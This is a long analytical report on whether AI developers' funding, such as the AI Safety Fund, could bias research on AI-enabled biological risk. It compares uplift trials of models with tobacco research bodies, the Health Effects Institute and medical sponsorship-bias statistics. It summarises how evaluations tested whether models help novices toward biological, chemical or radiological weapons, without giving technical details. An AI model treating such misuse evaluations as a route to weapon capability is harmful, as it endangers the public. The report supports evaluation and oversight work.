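None of this covers the decisions made before the trial was registered, the most important of which was to study novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Half of Active Site's participants came from a biological field, so the trial partly covers this group, but it can't show how much AI helps trained biologists. Righetti also stresses that the trial directly addressed only one kind of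 threat and that trials with experts will be much harder to run.

The choice of main outcome is also open to criticism. Requiring success at all three core tasks makes sense, because a person who fails at one of them can't build a virus, but so few participants succeeded at all three that the result was very uncertain. If the researchers had chosen keeping cells alive as the main outcome, the headline result would have been a large gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. The four hours of AI training may also have affected the result, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although the models could analyse photographs of experiments. Longer training might have raised the group's success rate, but it would also have made the participants less like ordinary novices.

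There is no sign that a funder pushed for any of these choices, and each has a sensible scientific reason. But they affected the headline more than any likely scoring bias would have.

Funders also decide whether anyone repeats the trial. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, and Righetti proposes a new round of trials every six months. If the Forum's members chose not to pay for another trial, they could keep citing a reassuring result from 2025, and neither registration nor blinding would reveal that choice.

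### Other uplift studies and who paid for them

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported large gains from AI on computer-based biology tasks at about the same time as the laboratory results. The study's 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

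Different funding probably doesn't explain the contrast. Many of the computer study's authors worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and it presumably bore much of the cost. Most of the others were at SecureBio. Both organisations also helped with Active Site's trial, and the two groups of novices used much the same generation of models. The obvious difference is in the work itself, since an AI model can do much of a written problem for its user but can't handle the cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws a similar conclusion. The factors of 4.16 and 1.42 also aren't directly comparable, because the first refers to accuracy on questions and the second to finishing a physical task.

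Developers have also run their own studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the company behind the fund's bacterial benchmark. Non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with or without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used one. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Satyapriya Krishna, the Amazon employee whom Hong and colleagues thank for help with the laboratory trial, also co-wrote this paper, a sign of how small the field is.

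Anthropic's trials of its own models had a more worrying result. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

In a small in-house trial, the AI developer Reflection compared novices who used its new model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a virus with novices who used another model, Kimi K3. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small, was not statistically significant and had a significant outlier, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because a small study without a significant result can't rule out a meaningful effect, and a comparison between two models doesn't by itself show how either compares with the internet alone. Reflection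 has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

| Study | Who paid | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard | Laboratory work | No significant difference on the main outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues | Presumably Scale AI, at least in part | Biology problems on a computer | Large uplift |
| Gupta and colleagues | Apparently Amazon | Plans for four kinds of weapon | Material uplift confirmed only for radiological weapons |
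| Anthropic's own trials | Anthropic | Plans for acquiring biological weapons | Notable uplift |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Reflection | A plan for reconstructing a virus | No significant result |

These studies show that companies sometimes publish evidence of danger from their own products. They can't show whether there is a sponsorship effect, a statistical tendency for results to favour whoever paid. Research on such effects in other fields usually compares large numbers of studies. Suppose there were three industry-funded uplift studies and three independent ones, and that all of the independent studies found uplift and none of the industry-funded ones did. Even a split that perfect would arise by chance one time in ten, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

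The real studies are harder to compare than those imaginary ones because they differ in their tasks, participants, models and funders. Only one clearly used pooled industry money, and it was also the only one done in a laboratory. Nobody can tell from this list whether the Forum's funding affected its modest result. Finding out would require trials of the same tasks, with similar novices and models, funded without the AI companies' money.

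## What happened when other industries pooled research money

Joint research bodies in other industries have lasted much longer than the AI Safety Fund, so more is known about their effects. American cigarette companies ran two such bodies, which helped them mislead the public about smoking. Vehicle makers and a government agency share the cost of a third, and both have come to trust its work.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

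In 1954, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. By then, medical journals had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. They could fund scientists who doubted the link, which would make the question still seem open and reassure smokers.

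The tobacco companies competed for the same smokers, and a company with a safer cigarette might have gained from research on its rivals' brands. But evidence against smoking in general threatened all of them, so the Council is a fair test of the prediction that pooling research money does little to weaken an interest that all the funders share.

The tobacco companies had a say in who became the Council's scientific director and who sat on its Scientific Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists who reviewed grant applications. In 1954, the committee hired Robert Hockett as associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry formed in 1943 to fund research supporting its position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that he was well placed to teach tobacco companies the sugar industry's methods, though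 his job history alone doesn't prove that he did.

Some of the money went to what the Council called Special Projects, which bypassed the advisory board. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended these projects, that six cigarette makers and the parent company of one of them approved the recommendations, and that lawyers then administered the work. If so, competing companies readily agreed on research that might help them all in court.

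These were a plaintiff's allegations, but a judge later upheld most of the government's fraud claims in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006). She treated the Special Projects as joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers. She found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence against smoking before 1964, while together they publicly denied its link to disease. An appeals court largely affirmed the ruling in 2009.

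The Council could fund sound research through its advisory board and still help mislead the public. These ordinary grants made it look like a scientific charity, and its annual reports and press releases promoted that image to readers who knew nothing about the lawyers. An outsider who checked only the quality of the board's grants would have missed the problem.

### The Center for Indoor Air Research

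By the 1980s, the companies faced a similar threat from research on second-hand smoke. The European Environment Agency describes their response as a repeat of the 1950s strategy. In 1988, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for outside studies of second-hand smoke and other indoor pollutants. It also funded research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as diet.

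The Center replaced an industry advisory group that had recommended which outside projects to fund. Charles Green, who led Reynolds's own research on second-hand smoke, belonged to that group and later joined the Center's board. He therefore helped govern a body that paid outsiders to study a question his employer was also studying.

*The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* uses internal documents to trace how one of the Center's projects began. In mid-1992, Michael Ogden, a chemist at Reynolds, proposed that the Center sponsor a nationwide survey of exposure to second-hand smoke. The companies expected the federal workplace-safety agency to propose a rule requiring smoke-free workplaces, and they wanted data to use against it. The Center told its board that the survey would be "a very significant enhancement" of an earlier Reynolds study of nine cities. Reynolds's staff ran the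 new study and did not fully disclose their role.

How much smoke people breathe is a good research question, but the sponsors had decided how they would use the answer before anyone collected the data, and one of them supplied the people who did the work. The Center's name on the study made it look more independent than it was.

The Center's interest in asthma would have been harder for an outsider to judge. Philip Morris was then arguing that damp homes, infections, heredity and cooking with gas could explain children's breathing problems. In 1997, the Center drafted a list of reasons to fund research on asthma and allergies, including that asthma was increasing, especially among inner-city residents, and that it could kill. A health charity might have given the same reasons. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* concludes that the Center used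 such research to play down the harm from second-hand smoke, but it relies on industry documents that outsiders could not read in 1997. Project titles would not have revealed that purpose, and they are the main evidence about most of the AI Safety Fund's second round.

### How the tobacco bodies ended

The 1998 settlement of US states' lawsuits against the major cigarette companies dissolved the Council, the Center and the industry's lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute. Kessler's 2006 ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them in form or function, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts. Her other sanctions were minor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she regretted that an appeals court had limited the sanctions she could impose.

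In 2000, between the settlement and the ruling, Philip Morris started its own research programme, which spent about $200 million over eight years and funded about 470 proposals. Critics noticed that its review panel had nearly the same structure as the Center's, and in 2005 three of its six advisers had ties to the Center. One company could rebuild much of the arrangement without any partners. This suggests that pooling was not what had made the Center untrustworthy, although pooling hadn't prevented it either.

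### The Health Effects Institute

Vehicle makers began sharing research costs because Congress required them in 1977 to prove that their vehicles did not threaten public health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust the industry's research, and the industry disputed the science behind the agency's rules. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, proposed a separate institute whose research both sides could trust. That institute, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), opened in 1980.

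Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, describe how it works. The EPA and the industry each paid about $3 million a year. The two sponsors approve appointments to the board, but the board then acts on its own and appoints the scientists who make up two separate committees:

- The *research committee* asks the sponsors what they need to know, designs a programme, invites applications and oversees the work. Outside reviewers also assess the proposals, and the board approves the final choice.
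- The *review committee* takes no part in choosing projects. It evaluates each finished study with the help of outside reviewers and writes a critique, which HEI publishes together with the researchers' report.

The account is well informed but not neutral, because Powers is one of its co-authors and Terry Keating, who wrote the part on HEI, worked for the EPA. Still, the description makes clear that the sponsors influence HEI's agenda, though they have no vote on individual projects. HEI also supervises researchers more closely than an ordinary grantmaker does, through detailed contracts and regular audits.

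Separating the two committees would be useful even without industry money, because a committee that has chosen a study and overseen it for years has a reason to think it was worth funding. At the Health Effects Institute (HEI), other people judge the result, and readers can see their objections. According to its slides, HEI also publishes all results, "positive and negative", so a sponsor cannot benefit from HEI quietly dropping a study after seeing the findings.

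The first board gave HEI credibility before the institute had produced any research. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired it, and its members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists no current employee of a vehicle maker on the board. All 20 members of the main research and review committees work or have worked at universities, and nobody sits on both committees.

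#### The reanalysis of the air pollution studies

HEI's most famous project re-examined two studies of fine particles, tiny pieces of soot and other matter that people inhale. The Harvard Six Cities Study and an American Cancer Society study had linked these particles to earlier death, and the EPA relied on both studies when it set stricter air standards in 1997. Lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether the studies were reliable. HEI organised a reanalysis of the original data, and in 2000 it reported that the main findings held up.

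HEI, which got half its core money from vehicle makers, had therefore confirmed evidence for rules that would cost them money. Nothing comparable came out of the tobacco companies' Special Projects. But the result also suited the EPA, which was defending its standards, so it shows HEI's independence only from the vehicle makers. HEI's studies of whether regulations work are a better test of its independence from the EPA. One published in 2025 was only partly favorable to the agency. It found that local measures against traffic congestion had little effect on problems at birth, but that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably helped.

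The original researchers could not post their data for critics to check because it contained private information about the people in the studies. HEI let a separate team reanalyze the data while keeping that information private. A similar arrangement could let outsiders check a dangerous finding about AI and biology without making the details public.

By comparison, industry sponsored a reanalysis of a study of miners exposed to diesel exhaust. The paper, *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*, acknowledges that the researchers had expected people to suspect the sponsors of influencing the work. Such suspicion does not make their analysis wrong, but they had to spend effort defending their motives, whereas HEI could point to the other sponsor.

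#### Criticism and money trouble

Early reviewers praised the quality of HEI's work but were less sure it was useful. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that both the EPA and the industry considered the research credible and objective. Because the two were opponents, their agreement is good evidence, though HEI had completed only four projects by then. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy questions, and GAO recommended more dialogue between the EPA and HEI.

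In 1993, a National Academy of Sciences review found that HEI's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The reviewers advised HEI to improve its relationship with its sponsors, look for money beyond the car industry and worry less about keeping the two halves of its funding equal. This somewhat supports giving the AI Safety Fund a manager close to the developers. HEI responded by broadening its board and mission and doing more reanalyses, and it kept sponsors out of its grant decisions.

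The equal split also had a practical drawback. The original agreement did not provide for increases, so the budget was still about $6 million in 2000, even though US consumer prices had roughly doubled in the meantime.

The split has recently become less equal. EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the next year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that programme, the public share fell from 45% to 30%. Some of it may instead have paid for HEI's research on oil and gas, which has its own sponsors. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips among them. The EPA's contracts for the oil and gas research more than doubled, so the agency still provided 56% of HEI's total income. A cut to one government budget can upset the balance that HEI's design depends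 on, though it is too early to conclude that the industry has gained control.

### Public programmes with industry advisers

Public money doesn't guarantee independence either, because a public agency may let companies shape its agenda. When the US government's National Cancer Institute was planning research on smoking in the late 1960s and 1970s, it invited tobacco company representatives onto its Tobacco Working Group. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it did so because it assumed that the companies wanted safer cigarettes, lacked their knowledge of the product, and needed them to put any improvement into practice. The programme's main goal became a safer cigarette.

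At about the same time, the National Institute of Dental Research was willing to work with the sugar industry while planning a programme against tooth decay. The programme focused on reducing the harm sugar does. A safer cigarette or better protection for teeth could have helped many people without requiring them to buy fewer cigarettes or less sugar.

The cancer agency's reasons were sensible, and they closely resemble the case for keeping AI developers involved in the AI Safety Fund. The risk is that research drifts towards solutions that leave the product on sale, even when everyone involved means well. For AI, that would mean many grants for filters and detection tools and few for studying whether a company should release a model.

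### Which features went with trustworthy results

The table compares the three research bodies with the AI Safety Fund.

| | Council for Tobacco Research | Center for Indoor Air Research | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | None known | None known | About half of core funding for most of its history | None announced |
| Who appoints the selectors | Tobacco companies had a say | Unclear; a company scientist sat on the board | A board that the EPA and industry both approve | Unclear; company employees oversee the current manager |
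| Control of publication | Lawyers allegedly administered the Special Projects | Company staff ran at least one study without full disclosure | HEI publishes all results with a critique | Grant terms are not public |
| Length of commitment | 1954 until the 1998 settlement | 1988 until the 1998 settlement | Since 1980, now with five-year research plans | One pool of money from 2023; no renewal announced |

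A long funding commitment did not distinguish the good body from the bad ones. The Council lasted more than 40 years, and stable funding probably helped it serve its sponsors. Cohen and colleagues' advice to set a fixed term for industry funding makes sense only if the companies have already given up control of the grants. Outside scientists on an advisory board weren't enough either, since both the Council and HEI had them.

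HEI differs more clearly in that one of its sponsors, a regulator, has interests that conflict with the industry's. A regulator usually has a reason to want evidence of harm, so HEI can fund research that its industry sponsors might not choose themselves. For example, *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure* describes three large HEI-funded studies of whether air pollution harms people even at today's low levels. Evidence that it does would strengthen the case for tighter limits, including limits on vehicles.

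HEI's sponsors also have no known way to get a favoured project funded without the scientists' approval. This is probably the easiest feature of these cases to copy. The Frontier Model Forum could promise that outside reviewers will assess every project it funds with the AI Safety Fund's remaining money, and that the reasons for each award will be published.

#### Why the cases cannot prove cause

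HEI had all these features at once, so one cannot tell from its record which of them mattered. They may also share a cause in the sponsors' motives. Vehicle makers needed research that a hostile regulator would believe, which gave them good reason to accept an independent board. Tobacco executives wanted to reassure smokers, and the appearance of independence was enough for that. If motive determined both the structure and the results, copying HEI's rules might achieve little for sponsors with different aims.

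Three cases are also weak evidence that public money made the difference. If it had no effect and exactly one of the three bodies was bound to turn out well, that body would still be the publicly funded one a third of the time. The two tobacco bodies are not even fully separate cases, because overlapping groups of companies ran them with similar aims.

These cases are also not typical. Whistleblowers and lawsuits made the tobacco industry's internal documents public, but no comparable litigation has opened HEI's files. HEI's good reputation could partly reflect how little outsiders have seen, although its published critiques make serious manipulation harder to hide. Many other industry pools have presumably funded useful but dull research that historians haven't studied. A fair estimate of how often pooled funding goes wrong would need a list of pools chosen without regard to how they turned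 out.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The tobacco cases are relevant to the AI Safety Fund because in both industries, competitors facing possible regulation funded joint research, and their employees governed the body in charge of it. The cases show that competition among the sponsors does not by itself stop such a body from serving their shared interest. This would be true even of companies with excellent intentions, because no one has the power to object.

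Kessler's ruling rested on evidence that tobacco companies privately accepted what they publicly denied. No comparable evidence exists about AI developers and biological risk, and the developers have said publicly that their models might help someone make a biological weapon. Their fund's biology grants have gone mostly to direct tests of that danger, whereas the Center for Indoor Air Research spent some of its money studying other possible causes of the harm attributed to tobacco smoke.

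Tobacco and AI products also create different incentives. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so honest research would mostly drive away a tobacco company's customers. If a test reveals that a model has a dangerous ability, an AI company can improve its safeguards and keep selling the model. Vehicle makers are a closer match to AI companies, because they too could reduce a harmful side effect by redesigning a useful product.

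The comparison with vehicle makers is inexact in other ways. Congress had put the burden of proof on them, whereas the AI Safety Fund grew out of a voluntary pledge. HEI is also much larger relative to its task. Its income in the year to June 2025 was $13.3 million, more than the AI Safety Fund's total since 2023. Air pollution researchers can follow people for years, while a new AI model may be out of date within months. If the National Academy of Sciences found HEI too slow for air quality rules, a close copy would be far too slow for decisions about releasing models.

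HEI's rule of publishing everything would also need to change, because some biological findings could help an attacker. A fund could keep most of the rule's benefit if a committee with no company employees decided what to withhold. The committee could then publish a critique of each study and state whether the withheld details would make the result look better or worse for the companies.

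## What statistics show about who pays and what is found

To estimate how often industry money affects results, researchers compare large numbers of studies with and without it, because the histories of a few research bodies can't show this. Medicine has by far the most studies to compare.

### Drugs, tobacco and food

The broadest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review's latest version, from 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

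Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. So even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, roughly four in five of the favourable company-sponsored results would also have been favourable under another funder.

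The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also matched the results less often, so a reader who looks only at the conclusion of such a study is more likely to be misled than one who reads the tables.

In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. The review grades the evidence more cautiously, as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Its evidence is weakest on harms, the closest match to AI safety research. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, and the confidence interval for the ratio of reassuring findings in sponsored studies to those in other studies runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made such findings much rarer or much more common.

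The gap was far larger in research on tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The articles' quality, topic, date and peer-review status did not explain the difference. A review's authors decide which evidence to include and how to weigh it, which probably leaves more room for a sponsor's view than a trial with a fixed outcome does. Barnes and Bero also grouped all industry ties together, so their figures don't show whether the companies' joint research bodies had more or less influence than a single company.

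Food research falls somewhere in between. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* covers ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings favoured the food industry in 55.6% of the articles with industry involvement and in 9.7% of a random sample without it. The gap was wider where a company had paid for the study directly or employed one of its authors. Unfavourable findings were about equally common in both groups, so the articles with industry involvement had a smaller share of neutral findings. This may be because companies paid for research on their products' possible benefits, while much of the other research had no bearing on their sales.

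### Why sponsored studies look better

A sponsorship effect doesn't by itself show that anyone did anything wrong. The Cochrane review found little sign that companies run worse studies. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Reviews of artificial sweeteners show a similar pattern. According to *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener makers had favourable results, against one of 23 without industry sponsors. But most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so readers could not have used a quality score to tell the groups apart.

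A company can also get good results from a well-run study by asking an easy question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the same company's drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. A drug can easily beat a placebo and still be worse than a competitor's. An AI developer could do the same by testing its safeguards only against unskilled attackers.

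Selective publication could produce the whole effect without any bias within a study. Suppose that companies and other funders each run 100 trials, and 50 in each group are favourable. If the other funders publish everything, and the companies publish all their favourable trials but only half of the rest, 50 of the 75 published company trials will be favourable. That is 67%, against 50% for the other funders, a ratio of 1.33, close to both of Cochrane's figures. Technology companies can also publish selectively. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Facebook study of a successful measure against hate speech, and say they know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed.

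Part of the explanation must be that companies know their products well and pay for large trials only when a drug is likely to work. A company that spent its money on hopeless drugs would not last long. But this innocent explanation can't easily account for contradictory results. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's own statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. Two rival drugs can't each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices, though the studies may have used different patients and prices.

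The statin makers' competing claims also illustrate firm-specific interests. A pool of all the statin makers would have little reason to favor one statin over another, but it would still have reason to want studies showing that doctors should prescribe statins to more people.

In animal research on the same drugs, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller benefits in the industry-sponsored studies, the opposite of the usual pattern. The industry-sponsored studies still had favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28 for the others. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animal studies. An AI developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has a similar reason to want accurate results, at least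 until it has to publish them.

Comparisons of published studies can't fully separate these explanations. At a 2023 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero recommended studying internal company documents and interviewing researchers and funders to find out how bias arises.

### Mixed funding and the missing test of pooling

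The evidence closest to the AI Safety Fund's situation comes from clinical trials with several kinds of funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials funded only by industry with trials funded by industry and other sources. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 industry-only trials (92%) and in 85 of the 106 mixed ones (80%).

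This is mildly encouraging for a fund that includes philanthropic money, but the outside money may not have caused the difference, because companies may pay alone for trials they expect to favour them, while public funders and charities join those with less certain outcomes. Four in five of the mixed trials still favoured the sponsor. Adding a charity's money to one company's is also different from adding a competitor's.

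None of these studies compares research that several rivals funded together with research that one of them funded alone, and none isolates the effect of an outside administrator. The Indian pollution audits come closest to isolating the administrator's effect, but that experiment changed several things at once. The AI Safety Fund's case for independence rests on joint funding and an outside administrator, so this is the central gap in the evidence about it.

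A recent review suggests that the gap is real, at least in medicine. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) examined 81 papers on policies for dealing with industry money in drug and device research. Nearly all of them concerned disclosure, and the review found "little to no research" on other remedies. It also found that studies of financial ties seldom separate them by type, size or how much control the sponsor had. The review's search ended in August 2023 and left out tobacco and food, so a test of pooling may exist in later work or in another field.

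The nutrition data might allow such a test. Large corporations and trade associations accounted for most of the industry involvement in those journals, and trade associations pool money from their members. Researchers could compare the findings of studies funded by associations with those of studies funded by single companies.

Disclosure is the remedy that researchers have studied most, and its results are disappointing. In the studies that Graham and colleagues collected, journal articles' median rate of compliance with disclosure rules was 33%. Randomised trials found that telling doctors about a conflict of interest did not noticeably change how much they trusted a study. The pilot paper for the AI Safety Fund's bacterial benchmark lacks a funding statement, which is therefore a common lapse, and adding one would help readers less than one might hope.

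### Which questions get asked

Holman and Bruner's simulation showed that sponsors can shape a field even if every result is accurate. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how companies influence research agendas in medicine, food, tobacco, mining and other industries. According to the University of Sydney's summary of the review, *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), 19 of them showed that industry tends to prefer research on things it can sell. For example, food companies favour studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, over studies of whole diets.

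Seven more articles used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. They describe companies building research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits, then spreading those agendas through conferences and committees. In the other ten, researchers described their experience, and those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses.

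However, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites other research that found commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic agendas. It criticises the methods on both sides because much of the work relied on interviews and surveys, and scientists may not notice what has influenced them.

This evidence is more relevant to the AI Safety Fund than the Cochrane ratios are, because a grant committee has a great deal of control over topics and usually much less over results.

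### Company money in AI research

Early research on AI funding mostly counted ties between academics and technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an early count which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

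Later studies have larger samples, but their figures depend heavily on what they count. Gnewuch and Ruas looked for industry funders in the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that named one rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted employers and found at least one company-affiliated author on 28% of 58,687 papers about language processing. They also found that the field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

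The most thorough check of disclosure concerns research on social media, not AI models, but two of the four companies it covers, Google and Microsoft, contribute to the AI Safety Fund. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for company ties among the researchers behind 295 papers in leading journals. They found recent funding, collaboration or employment ties behind 49% of the papers, although only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules seem to cover. The true figures are probably higher, because public records captured only 14% of the years of company funding found on journal editors' CVs.

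Most authors had no company ties, while a tenth of all authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. This fits Holman and Bruner's account of companies backing selected scientists, but companies may also seek out people who are already prominent.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The first topic puts more of the responsibility on users. The study can't show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers already interested in those topics.

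On AI safety itself, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five developers, including all four of the fund's corporate contributors, with papers from six American universities. The companies concentrated on testing models and adjusting their behaviour before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses and problems after release, such as medical advice or persuasion.

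That two-point gap is too small to support a strong claim that companies avoid awkward subjects, especially since Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The companies also gave about twice as large a share of their papers as the universities did to hallucinations and other errors of accuracy, which customers complain about. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on commercial incentives and on a widespread belief among AI researchers in catastrophic future risks. If that belief matters more than the incentives, replacing company money with money from donors who share it would not change the topics much. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic partners, helped pay for this study, so at least one partner also supports research that criticises the companies.

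None of these studies tests whether company-funded AI papers reach different findings from comparable independent ones. They show how common company ties are, how often authors hide or omit them and, less clearly, which topics the ties are associated with. Evidence on how the ties affect findings has to come from other fields.

### How far the medical results carry over

The sponsor of a drug trial obviously wants a particular result, but in AI safety a company may gain from a finding of either high or low risk. A developer can use an alarming result to show how capable its model is, to argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, or to sell protection. Security firms have an even more direct interest. In the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), three contributors from the security company Irregular disclose that the recommendations could expand the market for the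 company's services.

These opposite interests could hide a sponsorship effect when company-funded studies are compared with independent ones. Suppose that half of all independent studies find high risk. Among 100 company-funded studies, 50 have sponsors who want a finding of high risk, and two thirds of these studies find it. The other 50 have sponsors who want a finding of low risk, and one third of these studies find high risk. Half of the company-funded studies therefore find high risk too, so the comparison would show no effect even though funding had shifted the results in both groups. To detect the effect, a study would have to record which result each sponsor preferred, ideally before anyone saw the findings.

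The companies share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, which gives them at least one common reason to prefer findings that the risk of biological misuse is low. The tobacco results are therefore more relevant here than to AI research in general. But the effect of funding on findings is probably no larger than it was in tobacco research, because AI developers have more to gain from accurate research than cigarette makers did.

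The size of the effect would determine how soon anyone could detect it. If company funding raised the share of reassuring findings from 13% to 94%, as in the articles on second-hand smoke, fewer than ten comparable studies with company funding and as many without it would probably be enough. For an effect the size Cochrane found, such as a rise from 60% to 76%, an 80% chance of detection would require about 130 studies in each group. Only a handful of trials so far have tested whether AI helps people make biological weapons, so a bias as large as the one in drug research could go unnoticed for years.

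## How other present funds for this research are arranged

There are too few studies of AI and biology to measure how funders affect the findings, but funders' rules can be compared by how much room they leave for influence. Several other organisations now fund research on AI and biology or related subjects, and most have more money than the AI Safety Fund.

### A company's own grants

OpenAI also makes grants without partners. In one round it chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes. Its grant supports a project on sharing information about AI-related biological threats across borders, which differing national laws make difficult. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that the 14 grants total $1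 million, an average of about $71,000. Each winner can also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, made a much larger grant with clearer terms. It gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test. The money will expand a system that detects new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs, and should cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for this detection work and places no limit on what any part of the organisation may publish. The team that tests AI models has its own leadership and budget.

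That promise is more explicit than any the AI Safety Fund has made public about its own grants, so a single funder can, at least on paper, offer as much freedom to publish as a pooled fund. But the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, whose models SecureBio tests, and SecureBio still has reason to hope for a second grant, whatever it has been promised.

### The Alignment Project

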